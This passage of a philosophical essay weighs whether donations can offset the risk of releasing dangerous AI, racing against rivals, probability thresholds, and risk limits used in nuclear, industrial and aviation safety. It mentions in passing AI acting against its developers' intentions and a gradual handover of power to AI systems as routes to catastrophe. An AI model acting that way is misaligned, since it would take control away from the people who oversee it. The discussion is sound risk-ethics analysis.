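Foerster thinks that good acts can offset blame even if they can't make a wrong act permissible. The donor needs some concern for the people or animals he helps, because wanting only to clear his own record earns him no praise. If he gives a kidney to a stranger mainly to make up for eating meat, even 5 per cent of the praise such a gift usually earns may outweigh the blame for eating meat. Offsetting blame matters little to people whom a release puts in danger, because a generous donation might make the developer less blameworthy without making those people any safer.

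### An argument that offsetting would permit anything

John and colleagues also offer a proof against offsets that help someone other than the victim. It shows that five plausible claims can't all be true:

1. At least one wrong act becomes permissible if the person also saves others from a similar harm.
2. Some acts, such as Marvin's arson, are too serious for any offset.
3. If an offset can make one act permissible, some offset can do the same for an act that is only negligibly worse.
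4. If A is at least as seriously wrong as B, and B as C, then A is at least as seriously wrong as C.
5. The scale of seriousness has no large gaps.

The proof starts with the act in claim (1). Because the scale has no gaps, a series of acts, each negligibly worse than the one before, leads from this act to arson. By claim (3), every act in the series has an offset, including arson, which contradicts claim (2). John and colleagues give up claim (1) and conclude that carbon offsets never make it permissible to emit. They defend claim (5) by filling the scale with risky acts, since an act with a 2 per cent chance of killing someone is worse than an otherwise similar act with a 1 per cent chance.

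Claim (3) fits AI worst. Without it, there must be a cut-off between acts that a donation can offset and acts that no donation can. John and colleagues make this look absurd by imagining that $10,000 offsets one broken arm while millions of dollars can't offset a slightly worse break. But the price may rise without limit as acts approach the cut-off. A person whose utility has a ceiling sets her price for accepting a risk of death in this way. Her cut-off is sharp but not arbitrary, because her price is already enormous just below it. If offsets work the same way, a modest donation could make up for a subscription, although no donation could make up for a large chance of extinction.

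John and colleagues give another case against views that consider only people's prospects. A mercenary fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws the civilians her bulletproof vest, which lowers each person's risk of death by as much as the bullets raised it. She has still acted wrongly. This is a serious problem for the view that unchanged prospects are enough to make conduct permissible, but Barry and Cullity explicitly reject that view. Unlike someone who boards a plane or uses a chatbot, the mercenary set out to kill people.

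### Payment for an irreparable injury

Keating's *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* discusses the law under which injured people sue for damages. People have a duty to take reasonable care and, if they fail, a further duty to repair the harm. They may not choose to be careless and pay for the results instead, because money can replace a walking stick but not a leg.

The law does little to repair the harm of a death. In medieval England, a claim for an injury ended when either the victim or the wrongdoer died. An English statute of 1846 let dependants recover the money they would probably have received from the dead person, and American states copied it. In most of the United States, a wrongdoer still doesn't have to pay for what life was worth to the person who lost it. Judges and commentators quote an adage that it is cheaper to kill a victim than to maim him. In New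 York City between 1984 and 1993, juries awarded an average of just over $1 million for a wrongful death and over $3 million for an injury.

Keating concludes that regulators must set standards of precaution in advance where an injury would be irreparable. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue and so the threat of damages could not deter a developer.

His argument counts against treating the donation as payment for permission to impose the risk. The developer owes care to everyone its system could kill, and those people haven't agreed to release it from that duty in return for a payment to a charity. The argument doesn't rule out every donation, because money spent before a catastrophe can pay for precautions. But if the donation makes the developer's own system safer, it pays for care the developer may already owe, and on Barry and Cullity's view it then doesn't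 count as an offset.

### Dickens's price for an AI subscription

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral Offsetting* observes that carbon is easy to measure, but that the right donation to offset other kinds of harm is hard to calculate. Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, tried to calculate it for AI subscriptions in October 2025. He assumes that money from subscribers helps companies build a dangerous superhuman AI slightly sooner. Using a model, he estimates that offsetting each dollar spent on a subscription takes an average of $0.87 in donations to AI safety charities, or about $17 a month for a $20 monthly subscription.

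Dickens uses four inputs:

- *v* is how much a dollar of revenue raises a company's valuation. He takes $7 as typical, but investors had valued Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, at 36 times its revenue.
- *f* is the fraction of its valuation that a company raises and spends, between 5 and 20 per cent.
- *E* is what AI companies will spend in 2026, which he puts at $66 billion.
- *T* is the yearly cost of cancelling all the harm these companies do. He guesses that this would take 10 to 100 times the $30 million to $100 million that the AI safety field spends now, so *T* lies between $0.3 billion and $10 billion.

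The extra spending that a subscription causes is a fraction of all AI companies' spending, and the subscriber owes the same fraction of *T*. For each dollar of subscription, the donation is

*D* = *v* × *f* × *T* / *E*.

The table begins with central values of $7, 10 per cent, $1.7 billion and $66 billion, and then changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Donation per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 cents |
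| *v* = $1 | 0.3 cents |
| *v* = $36 | 9.3 cents |
| *f* = 5% | 0.9 cents |
| *f* = 20% | 3.6 cents |
| *T* = $0.3 billion | 0.3 cents |
| *T* = $10 billion | 10.6 cents |
| *E* = $84 billion | 1.4 cents |
| *v*, *f* and *T* all at their highest | 109 cents |

Dickens's own assumptions imply a value of $84 billion for *E*. He counts $63 billion raised by three companies and assumes that this is half of the industry's spending and will last 18 months.

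Dickens ran a simulation with uncertain inputs, and its median result was 6 cents. The average of 87 cents is close to what the formula gives with *v*, *f* and *T* all at their highest, so it must come mainly from rare runs with values outside the ranges he describes. Averaging the required donation also overstates how much a subscriber needs to give. Suppose a subscription adds one unit of risk, and a donated dollar is equally likely to remove one unit or a hundredth of a unit. The subscriber needs to give either $1 or $100, which averages $50.50. But a donated dollar removes 0.505 units on average, so $1.98 is enough to keep the expected risk where it was.

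The result could also be far too low. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package of precautions would lower the chance of a global catastrophe at a cost of $4 trillion per percentage point. If AI companies together add one percentage point of risk a year, and removing it costs that much, the central estimate rises more than 2,000-fold, from 2 cents to about $42. Shulman and Thornley's figure is cautious and includes measures against war and pandemics, so it may be a poor guide to the price of AI safety.

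The formula also has the odd result that if AI companies spend twice as much and *T* stays the same, each subscriber owes half as much, even though the extra spending presumably makes the danger worse. On the other hand, Dickens divides the whole cost of cancelling the harm among everyone who adds to it, and Berkey thinks a conscientious offsetter should pay roughly that share.

Dickens admits that he has no idea what *T* is, and that it is "clearly false" that money alone can make AI safe. He also leaves open whether offsetting makes moral sense. He decided to donate $1 for each dollar he spent on his Claude subscription. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, had earlier suggested the same rule.

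### A pledge for people who work at AI companies

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a pledge for safety staff at AI companies. Those who signed would promise not to work on making AI more powerful. They would take on a project, including one the company called safety work, only if they expected it to do more good than harm, and they would not let the prospect of promotion or respect draw them into other work. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch with safety experts outside the companies.

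Another participant preferred that staff pledge part of their salaries to safety causes to offset their contribution to capabilities, and asked whether the right share was 1 per cent, 200 per cent or something in between. One respondent guessed about 100 per cent on average, because a unit of safety does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities does harm but is hard to buy. The participant who had asked thought that capabilities spending was about 1,000 times safety spending, and that a 10 per cent pledge by all employees might cut the ratio to 10 to one. That holds only if salaries make up nearly all capabilities spending. If they make up a fifth, the ratio falls to about 50 to one.

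Other replies raised objections that would hold even if someone could work out the right share. One was that the donation would add to the donor's own harm. Suppose someone takes a job at an AI company because he thinks this makes AI safer, and he donates to organisations that follow the same strategy. If the strategy is wrong, his job and his donation both do damage. Safety research can also encourage companies to release more dangerous systems. A useful offset would have to do good in the circumstances where his job does harm, so he should perhaps give to people who think he ought to resign.

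Another objection was that a donation to AI safety leaves the donor's financial motive in place. Someone who donates a tenth of his salary to a cause he values still wants the salary to grow, and still has a reason to do whatever the company asks. One participant thought that only a promise to "burn" nearly everything above about $100,000, by giving it to a random ineffective charity, would make it much easier to resist pressure from the company. Such a gift would weaken the financial motive but offset almost none of the donor's contribution to risk.

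### When the price is unknown and when there is none

Some of the replies on LessWrong sound alike but differ on whether an offset is impossible or only very expensive. One participant said there was no offsetting the creation of a "world ender", but then explained that some things have no practical offset because the price is far above what buyers of offsets would expect to pay. Another wrote that some ways of helping the world "do not funge against" some ways of harming it, which means that no amount of that help makes up for the harm. A third used a comparison with murder to argue against economic reasoning about moral duties, and that comparison also implies that no payment would be enough.

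Uncertainty about the price is manageable when the contribution to risk is small. If the central estimate from Dickens's formula is 100 times too low, the subscriber owes $1.80 for each dollar she spends, and she could pay that to be safe. The developer could not cover a similar error, because offsetting its one percentage point of risk already costs $4 trillion at Shulman and Thornley's rate, and a hundredfold error would raise that to more than three years of the world's output. The rate is probably too low for such a large reduction, because later measures tend to achieve less than the first ones.

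Someone who thinks no payment can offset the risk faces a different difficulty, which is that this view may condemn the subscriber as well as the developer. The subscriber adds a tiny amount of risk, as drivers do, and hardly anyone thinks driving is wrong. One participant on LessWrong doubted that many people consider work on capabilities as bad as murder, and the comparison is even weaker for a $20 subscription. The objector needs a threshold of risk, or a distinction like Byrne's between killing people and making their deaths more likely, to forbid the release without also forbidding the subscription.

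Premise (4) is therefore too general. A subscriber's donation can remove more expected risk than her subscription adds, and it can protect the people she puts at risk, because extinction threatens everyone. The premise does hold for the developer's donation in the example. The developer hasn't said which project the money will pay for, so it can't show that the project will reduce the risk by one percentage point, or that the reduction will come before the release endangers anyone. If the project only stops other companies from doing something dangerous, the developer gets no credit for it on Barry and Cullity's view and only limited credit on Berkey's.

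Even people who reject offsetting altogether may think the developer should donate. John and colleagues say that a passenger who has taken a wrongful flight may have a duty to pay for emissions reductions, although the payment doesn't make the flight permissible. Similarly, a developer that has released a dangerous system may have a duty to fund protection against it, but paying would not entitle the developer to release another.

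## Avoiding unsafe acts or minimising total risk

If no payment entitles the developer to release a dangerous system, perhaps it must not release one. This is step (5) of the case against exchange, that safety requires refraining from unsafe acts. An equally natural but competing view is that people should do whatever makes a catastrophe least likely.

Robert Nozick described the same conflict for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a mob will kill five people unless the sheriff hangs an innocent man. If the sheriff's goal is to minimise violations of rights, he should hang the man, because one violation is fewer than five, but if rights are side constraints, he must not. Tarsney uses such cases as a test in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Someone who would commit one act of a certain kind to prevent several later ones wants to minimise their number, while someone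 who refuses accepts a constraint. The constraint holds even if the later acts would be her own, so she must not tell one lie to avoid a situation in which she would tell five.

The goal is to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, and the constraint is not to do anything that could cause one. The two usually lead to the same choice, but they conflict when a dangerous act would prevent a more dangerous one. Nozick may have wanted an exception for such cases. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, reads him as an absolutist about rights but points to a footnote in which he nearly retracts this. There Nozick leaves open whether people may violate constraints to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". A developer who builds a dangerous system to forestall a worse one claims to be violating a constraint for that reason.

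### Building before a more careless rival

In an email to Elon Musk proposing what became OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

Suppose the example developer's system has a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a rival is working on a similar system with a 3 per cent chance. If the developer refrains, the rival releases its system and the risk is 3 per cent. If the developer releases first and the rival gives up, the risk is 1 per cent. Anyone who wants to minimise total risk has to favour the developer's release, while anyone who accepts the constraint has to oppose it, even though the risk is then three times as high.

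The argument for building fails if the rival doesn't give up, because with both systems in use the risk is almost 4 per cent. Let *a* be the risk from the developer's system and *b* the risk from the rival's. Let *r* be the chance that the rival releases its system if the developer refrains, and *q* the chance that it does so if the developer goes first. Going first lowers the total risk only if

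*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b* × *q* < *b* × *r*.

The table shows how low *q* has to be when *b* is 3 per cent. The last column assumes that hurrying to be first doubles the developer's own risk.

| Chance of a rival release if the developer refrains (*r*) | Own risk 1% | Own risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | *q* below 67% | *q* below 34% |
| 75% | *q* below 42% | *q* below 9% |
| 50% | *q* below 17% | never |
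| 30% | never | never |

If the rival is otherwise certain to go ahead, the developer needs at least a one in three chance of stopping it by going first. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead, going first has to cut that to below 17 per cent. It could easily raise the chance instead, since a successful release shows competitors that the technology works and that customers want it.

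*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the same argument for countries, mainly the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. Supporters of racing believe that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. The table gives a country's payoffs as these supporters see them, and then after two corrections by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

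| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the added risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a doubtful advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

The added risks lower the payoff when both sides race. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. Better technical methods also address only one danger, that AI acts against its developers' intentions. They don't stop the winner from misusing obedient AI, or stop a country from starting a war to avoid losing the race. AI that can locate nuclear submarines could also tempt a country to strike first. A lead may also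 be less of an advantage, because a competitor that is only slightly behind may be too strong to dominate. It can also catch up by stealing the leader's model, or slow the leader down by sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the bottom row, a country never does worse by racing. If its rival refrains, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by refraining. Racing is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race, unless the country's own choice affects what the rival does.

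Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on that influence, and they give reasons to expect it. A country that races may convince its rival that the rival must race too. If racing made the rival certain to race, racing would be worth 1, and refraining would be worth more if it kept the probability of the rival racing below two thirds. A country that refrains can also negotiate an agreement with inspections and penalties, which would make racing less attractive to both sides. In 2025, they saw no race between countries yet, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race whatever the other country does, a case they consider unrealistic.

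A company can't sign treaties or impose sanctions, so it has less influence than a country, and the example developer may be less able to change a rival's plans. It can still support regulation that would bind both companies, which the constraint permits. The constraint might forbid some of what countries can do, such as threatening to sabotage or bomb the other side's AI projects to deter racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this proposal and accept that it could escalate to nuclear war.

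### The case for the constraint

A defender of the constraint needs some reason to refrain even when building would lower the total risk. Three claims could supply it:

- (a) Nobody may expose other people to a risk of death without their consent.
- (b) An agent answers for its own acts in a way that it doesn't answer for other people's.
- (c) If every agent that could cause the catastrophe refrains, the catastrophe doesn't happen.

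In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends a weaker version of claim (a). He objects to weighing total risks against total benefits, because a benefit to some people can then justify endangering others against their will. For instance, the neighbours of a polluting factory bear all of its health risk but get a small share of its economic benefits. He notes that mainstream economics doesn't endorse taking money from rich people for a poor woman if they object, but standard risk analysis allows them to endanger her over her objections if they gain enough. He proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Someone who wants to impose a risk on a particular person would then have to justify exposing that person to it, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

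Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that the right not to be put at risk can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving comes close to meeting this condition, because most people who are endangered by other people's cars also travel by car or rely on deliveries and ambulances. The example developer's release would expose everyone on Earth, including people who will never use the system. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, each of them would need about 5 per cent more consumption for life to compensate for the risk. If the release makes Americans richer but leaves a farmer in Malawi no better off, it fails Hansson's condition, however large the total benefit is.

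The condition gives less support to refraining when there is a careless rival. If the release really would lower everyone's risk from 3 per cent to 1, it is in Ms Smith's interest, and she would have reason to consent to it. A defender of the constraint can answer that one company acting on its own estimates is not an equitable system. That is a good answer, but it is an objection only to the company making the decision. A public body that had examined the evidence might be entitled to approve the same release.

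Claim (b) explains why the rival's plans don't excuse the developer. Suppose two companies release dangerous systems and each says, truthfully, that the other would have done so anyway. If this excused one of them, it would excuse both, and nobody would be responsible for something both chose to do. It makes more sense to hold both responsible. But the developer's innocence doesn't protect the people at risk. The difference between a 3 per cent and a 1 per cent risk is 160 million expected deaths. A defender of claim (b) has to think that the developer's special responsibility for its own acts matters more than this difference, or accept Nozick's possible exception.

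Claim (c) is about what happens when everyone follows the same principle. Suppose two developers each believe their own system has a 1 per cent risk and the other's has a 3 per cent risk. If both try to minimise total risk, each has a reason to go first. If each system's true risk is 3 per cent and both developers release, the total risk is 5.9 per cent. If both had observed the constraint, neither system would exist. Developers who agreed on accurate estimates could avoid this outcome without a constraint, but competitors seldom agree about which of them is less careful.

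The claim offers no assurance if even one capable agent ignores the constraint, which is the situation described in the argument for building. It also fails for catastrophes that no single act causes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention two: a series of disruptions that gradually wears down a society's ability to cope, and a slow transfer of power to AI systems by people who each have a good reason to rely on them a little more. People could still lose control even if every agent refrained from acts that might individually cause a catastrophe. Refraining from such acts also cannot prevent an asteroid impact or a natural pandemic.

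### From a ban on all risk to a threshold

The constraint also needs a definition of "could cause". Huemer distinguishes three ways for an absolute rule to deal with uncertainty. It can forbid an act if there is any chance that the act breaks the rule, only if the act is certain to break it, or if the chance exceeds some threshold.

A rule against any chance of catastrophe forbids every option, including doing nothing, so it can't guide anyone. Huemer illustrates this with promise-breaking. Whatever someone does, there is a tiny probability that it breaks a promise she has forgotten. In the same way, a biology teacher might be training a future terrorist, and a developer that decides against a release might leave the field to the company that destroys the world. A rule against only acts certain to cause a catastrophe would forbid no release, because no release is certain to cause one.

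Some absolutists try to avoid the problem of small probabilities by forbidding only intended harm, as in the doctrine of double effect. On this view a pilot must not aim at civilians, but he may sometimes bomb a military target knowing that civilians will probably die. Huemer argues that the problem remains, because a person may be unsure whether the man he intends to harm is innocent. The doctrine is even less useful against catastrophic risk. Hardly anyone who builds AI intends to kill everyone, so the doctrine's absolute ban would not cover the developer's release.

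The remaining option is a probability threshold. Most people who propose one just choose a number, but Tarsney tries to derive it. In his example, a man wants to watch a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. If the chance that he promised is 50 per cent or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and only painting can reach the highest. He therefore has no good reason to choose the game. If the chance is lower, this argument doesn't settle what he should do.

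A threshold of 50 per cent would be absurdly high for extinction, but Tarsney presents it as the minimum caution that rationality requires, so stricter principles remain possible. He also finds that the threshold can fall almost to zero when a person is very uncertain about the value of everything else at stake. This finding suits a defender of the constraint better, but she still lacks a specific threshold.

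Anyone who uses a threshold also needs a probability to compare with it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that people almost never know the probabilities outside textbook cases with dice and coins. For a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. In his example, a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty can still reasonably refuse to let somebody point it at his head and pull the trigger. Similarly, a developer's estimate of 0.6 per cent may be good enough for planning its budget without being good enough for everyone else to stake their lives on.

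### Two acts that pass separately

Even with perfect estimates, a threshold for single acts leads to a problem that Jackson and Smith (2006) raised in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are going down a mountain, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He may kill a skier who is attacking on purpose, but not one who doesn't know what he is doing, and he can't tell which kind either skier is. The chance that each skier is innocent is just below the marksman's threshold, so the marksman may shoot either of them. But if he shoots both, the chance that he kills at least one innocent person is above the threshold.

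A threshold of 1 per cent per release allows a developer to make a release with a risk of 0.6 per cent, and then another. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 1.2 per cent after two such releases and 9.7 per cent after seventeen, even though each release is within the limit.

Not every conflict of this kind is a paradox. Huemer describes a bomb that Susan can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. The first cut changes what the second one does, so she shouldn't cut the second wire whether or not she has a threshold. In the developer's case, the two releases need not affect each other, and the conflict comes entirely from adding up their risks.

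Tarsney replies that the marksman should judge each choice separately and has no reason to judge the pair. He says the same if the marksman kills both skiers with one bullet but could have shot them one at a time, because the marksman still has two decisions to make. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is a single decision, and its risk is above the threshold. So the marksman may kill both with one bullet only if he could also have used two. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. His view would also let the developer easily get round the threshold by dividing a dangerous project into stages and deciding on each one in turn.

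Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that constraints protect individual people. Each shot endangers a different skier, so taking both shots puts nobody's rights at greater risk than taking one. This is more convincing than Tarsney's reply in the skier case, but it doesn't help with extinction, because both releases endanger the same eight billion people, each of whom faces a risk of 1.2 per cent after the second release.

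Counting only the risk to each person also gives the wrong answer for smaller catastrophes. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in several ways and must not impose a risk above 10 per cent on any innocent person. Under this rule, he may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, but he may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it. This would certainly kill a million innocent people, but it is allowed because each of them had only a 10 per cent chance of their city being picked.

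### A ceiling that works as a budget

A ceiling on the developer's total risk would stop it from dividing a large risk into small ones. If the ceiling is 1 per cent and the first release carries a 0.6 per cent risk, the second may add only about 0.4. Some laws and company policies already limit risk, though not all of them add risks up this way.

Huemer asks whose acts should count towards the total risk. In his example, juries must keep the risk of punishing innocent people below a limit. If each jury is responsible only for its own verdicts, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence needs stronger evidence in its next case than a new jury would. If all juries share one limit, every conviction anywhere makes the next one harder to justify. Even a very cautious policy eventually reaches the limit, because a large country holds millions of trials.

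Both versions of the constraint are awkward to apply to AI. If every developer has its own ceiling of 1 per cent, fifteen developers may together impose a risk of 14 per cent, and a developer that has used up its allowance can found another company. If they share one ceiling, the first to release may use all of it, leaving none for a later developer with a safer and more useful system. Some authority would have to divide up a shared ceiling, but the argument for the constraint includes no rule for doing so.

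Within the ceiling, the developer can still trade one risk for another by withdrawing its first system, or making it safer, and using the room for a second. A tenth of a percentage point of risk then counts the same whatever its source, which is the fungibility that premise (3) denies. The risk can also be valued by the benefit of the best release that the developer has to give up to stay within its limit. If reductions in other people's risks count towards the total, the developer can use its vaccine plants to make room for more risk of its own. A stricter rule would count only risks from the developer's own systems. Under either rule, the developer can't exceed the limit in exchange for money or medical progress.

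Anyone setting a ceiling on risk also has to decide whether it limits the world's total risk or only the risk that somebody adds. If nuclear war and pandemics already put the world above the limit, a ceiling on total risk rules out every option, including doing nothing. People then need another principle for choosing between the options, and the obvious one is to minimise risk, which is the goal the ceiling was supposed to replace. A ceiling on added risk avoids this problem, but it ignores existing dangers that an action would reduce. For example, a ceiling of 1 per cent would forbid a system that added two percentage points of risk, even if it removed five from other sources.

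Huemer avoids all these problems by giving up absolute rules. If the certainty of breaking a rule counts against an act with weight *W*, a probability *p* of breaking it counts with weight *p* × *W*. Two small risks are then about twice as bad as one, and the weight doesn't jump at any threshold. *W* can be so large that only extreme benefits outweigh it. But a large enough benefit can then justify risking survival, and if *W* is fixed, the benefit required per unit of risk stays the same as the risk grows, whereas it rises for a person deciding about her own life.

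### When to stop investigating

A developer that isn't sure whether the risk from its release is below the limit can delay the release until it knows more. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) explains why the delay may never end. If the possible harm is unlimited, another year of study always seems worth the money, because nothing else it could buy matters as much. Every existential risk then threatens to swallow the resources for all other projects, like a black hole.

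Many people avoid this problem by ignoring threats whose probability is too low or supported by too little evidence. Munthe considers any such cut-off arbitrary. A cut-off also conflicts with the usual reason for worrying about existential risks, that the harm would be so great that even unlikely threats matter. His objection also applies to the constraint against unsafe acts, because that constraint needs its own cut-off.

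Munthe proposes weighing the downsides of precaution. Further study costs money, may create risks of its own and delays the benefits of the technology. There are many options between using a technology at once and never using it, each involving more investigation than the last. If one of them is good enough, it becomes much harder to justify taking either more precaution or less. A new drug needs less testing if patients have no treatment than if they already have a decent one. People who live for 300 years should be reluctant to take any risk to live for 400, whereas people with a life expectancy of 30 can't regard their present situation as good enough.

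But he sees no easy way to define "good enough". If it means a reasonable compromise between the options, an unlimited harm on one side pulls the compromise towards spending everything on precaution. "Good enough" would have to be an absolute standard, and he doesn't have one. He slightly prefers the practical solution of deciding in advance when an investigation will end and what would make people abandon it. People are reluctant to start a project with no end, and once they start an ambitious one, they find reasons to continue. He accepts that the exact limits will be somewhat arbitrary, because the aim is to get reasonable precautions adopted at all.

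The example developer could follow this advice by announcing, before it tests its system, how long the tests will last and which results would rule out a release. This would prevent endless delay and protect the public from a developer that keeps testing until it gets the result it wants. But if the tests end without showing whether the risk is above the limit, the developer still needs a default, and Munthe's argument doesn't determine whether that should be to release or to refrain. Hansson's right supports refraining, because the developer has to justify exposing people to the risk.

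### Rules and convenient reasoning

To decide whether building first would lower the total risk, the developer has to estimate its own risk, its rival's risk and how the rival will react. It has a financial interest in all three estimates. In the first row of the earlier table, the case for building looks strong if the developer's risk is 1 per cent. If the true figure is 3 per cent, the same as the rival's, going first can't lower the total risk whatever the rival does.

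Some people in AI safety prefer simple rules, such as not founding a company that makes AI more powerful, because people who judge each act by its expected results can talk themselves into joining such a company, or even helping to speed up chip production. Evidence about what does good keeps changing, so it is hard for them or anyone else to tell a self-serving change of mind from an honest one. A company that trusts its own motives can likewise conclude that the world would be worse off if it fell behind, and refuse to give up much for a pause.

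Others reply that people also choose convenient rules, and convenient readings of them. A developer could adopt the rule "never be the most careless company" and follow it while imposing an enormous risk. Two people may agree that honesty is essential, but one may think it only forbids lying while the other thinks it requires giving everyone an accurate picture of all the important facts. People who take rules seriously also disagree about whether any rule forbids work that makes AI slightly more capable.

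The reply shows that having rules is not enough, but it is weaker against rules that a group has already agreed on. Once colleagues, employees and the public know a rule, a company that wants to drop it must do so openly and explain why, whereas someone who privately recalculates the expected results doesn't have to tell anyone. Rules therefore help most when people adopt them before knowing whom they will inconvenience, and when they are precise enough for outsiders to notice a breach.

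None of this shows that the constraint is the right moral theory. Someone whose only goal is to minimise total risk could accept all of it and commit to a rule because she distrusts her own estimates. She would still want an exception when the evidence is overwhelming, which someone who believes in the constraint for its own sake would refuse.

### What step (5) can require

A developer can't refrain from every act that might cause a catastrophe, so step (5) is false if "unsafe" means carrying any risk. If it means exceeding a risk threshold set for each act, a developer can follow the rule and still impose as much risk as it likes by spreading it over several acts. Step (5) makes most sense as a limit on the total risk from a developer's acts. But then whether an act is unsafe also depends on what the developer has already released and who shares its limit. Safety therefore requires someone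 to track the total and decide who may use the remaining allowance, as well as developers refraining from unsafe acts.

A careless rival could justify an exception if the difference in risk were large and the evidence good. If a rival were certain to release a system with a 30 per cent risk of killing everyone, and releasing one with a 1 per cent risk would certainly stop it, refusing would add more than two billion expected deaths. It is hard to believe that a developer should accept those deaths to avoid an unsafe act of its own. But in a real case the developer would be guessing at all these figures and would profit from releasing its system, so the decision should belong to someone who represents the people at risk.

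The developer in the original example hasn't mentioned a rival. It wants to add one percentage point of risk to gain benefits, but it hasn't shown that everyone it endangers will share in them. Under Hansson's condition, it must refrain until it can show this.

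## Limits that cost may not override in law, engineering and company policy

Nuclear regulators, factory inspectors and aircraft engineers have long had to decide how much risk to allow when an accident could kill many people, and many of them combine a fixed limit with a trade-off. An activity whose risk exceeds the limit may not go ahead, however useful it is. Below the limit, the operator has to make the activity safer only where the improvement is worth roughly what it costs. AI companies have adopted parts of this approach, but some of their limits depend on what their rivals do.

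### Nuclear plants, factories and aircraft

The US Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to give the public adequate protection. In 1985, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its rule on backfits, which are changes to plants that already have a licence, so that the benefits of a backfit had to justify its costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule, and the court ruled for the group because the rule improperly allowed the NRC to consider costs, according to a case summary, ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC rewrote the rule, and the court upheld the new version two years later (ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989)). In that second decision, the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, the judges restated that the NRC may not let costs affect the standard of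 adequate protection itself.

The NRC now decides in two steps. Suppose a filter would cost $50 million and prevent harm worth $20 million. If a plant needs the filter to reach adequate protection, the NRC must require it, whatever it costs. If the plant already provides adequate protection, the filter has to pass a cost test, which it fails. Adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, and the rule doesn't define it with a number. Cost could therefore still influence the standard unofficially, since a regulator who knows that a stricter standard would close half the industry may be slow to adopt it.

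Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three regions. A risk to a member of the public above about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. The limit for workers is about 1 in 1,000. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If a risk falls in between, the company must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

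The Executive has no fixed formula for "grossly", but its guidance mentions a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a company has to spend up to £4 million per death prevented when the risk is low and up to £20 million when it is high. The price of safety therefore rises as the risk approaches the limit, as it does for a person whose utility has a ceiling, and this makes the limit less abrupt than a bare threshold.

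The example developer's one percentage point, spread over a century, gives each person an extra risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the British limit for the public. If the whole risk falls in one year, that year's risk is a hundred times the limit. The Executive is also stricter about accidents that kill many people. It treats the risk of an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Risk analysts often lower such limits in proportion to the number of deaths. That rule wasn't designed for extinction, but if extended that far, it would allow an accident that kills eight billion people only about once in 800 billion years.

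Aircraft certification rules in Europe and the United States limit how likely each possible failure of an aircraft's systems may be. A catastrophic failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable, meaning a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from the record of older aircraft, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a particular failure at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of happening to any of them in that time.

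This kind of risk budget would stop a developer from spreading a large risk over many small releases. It works only because engineers can list the possible failures and regulators can divide the allowance among those failures.

A second aviation rule forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The rule protects passengers if the manufacturer's estimate is wrong. If a part that is expected to fail once in ten billion hours actually fails once in ten million, an aircraft with an independent backup can still land.

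### Efficient, feasible and safe precaution

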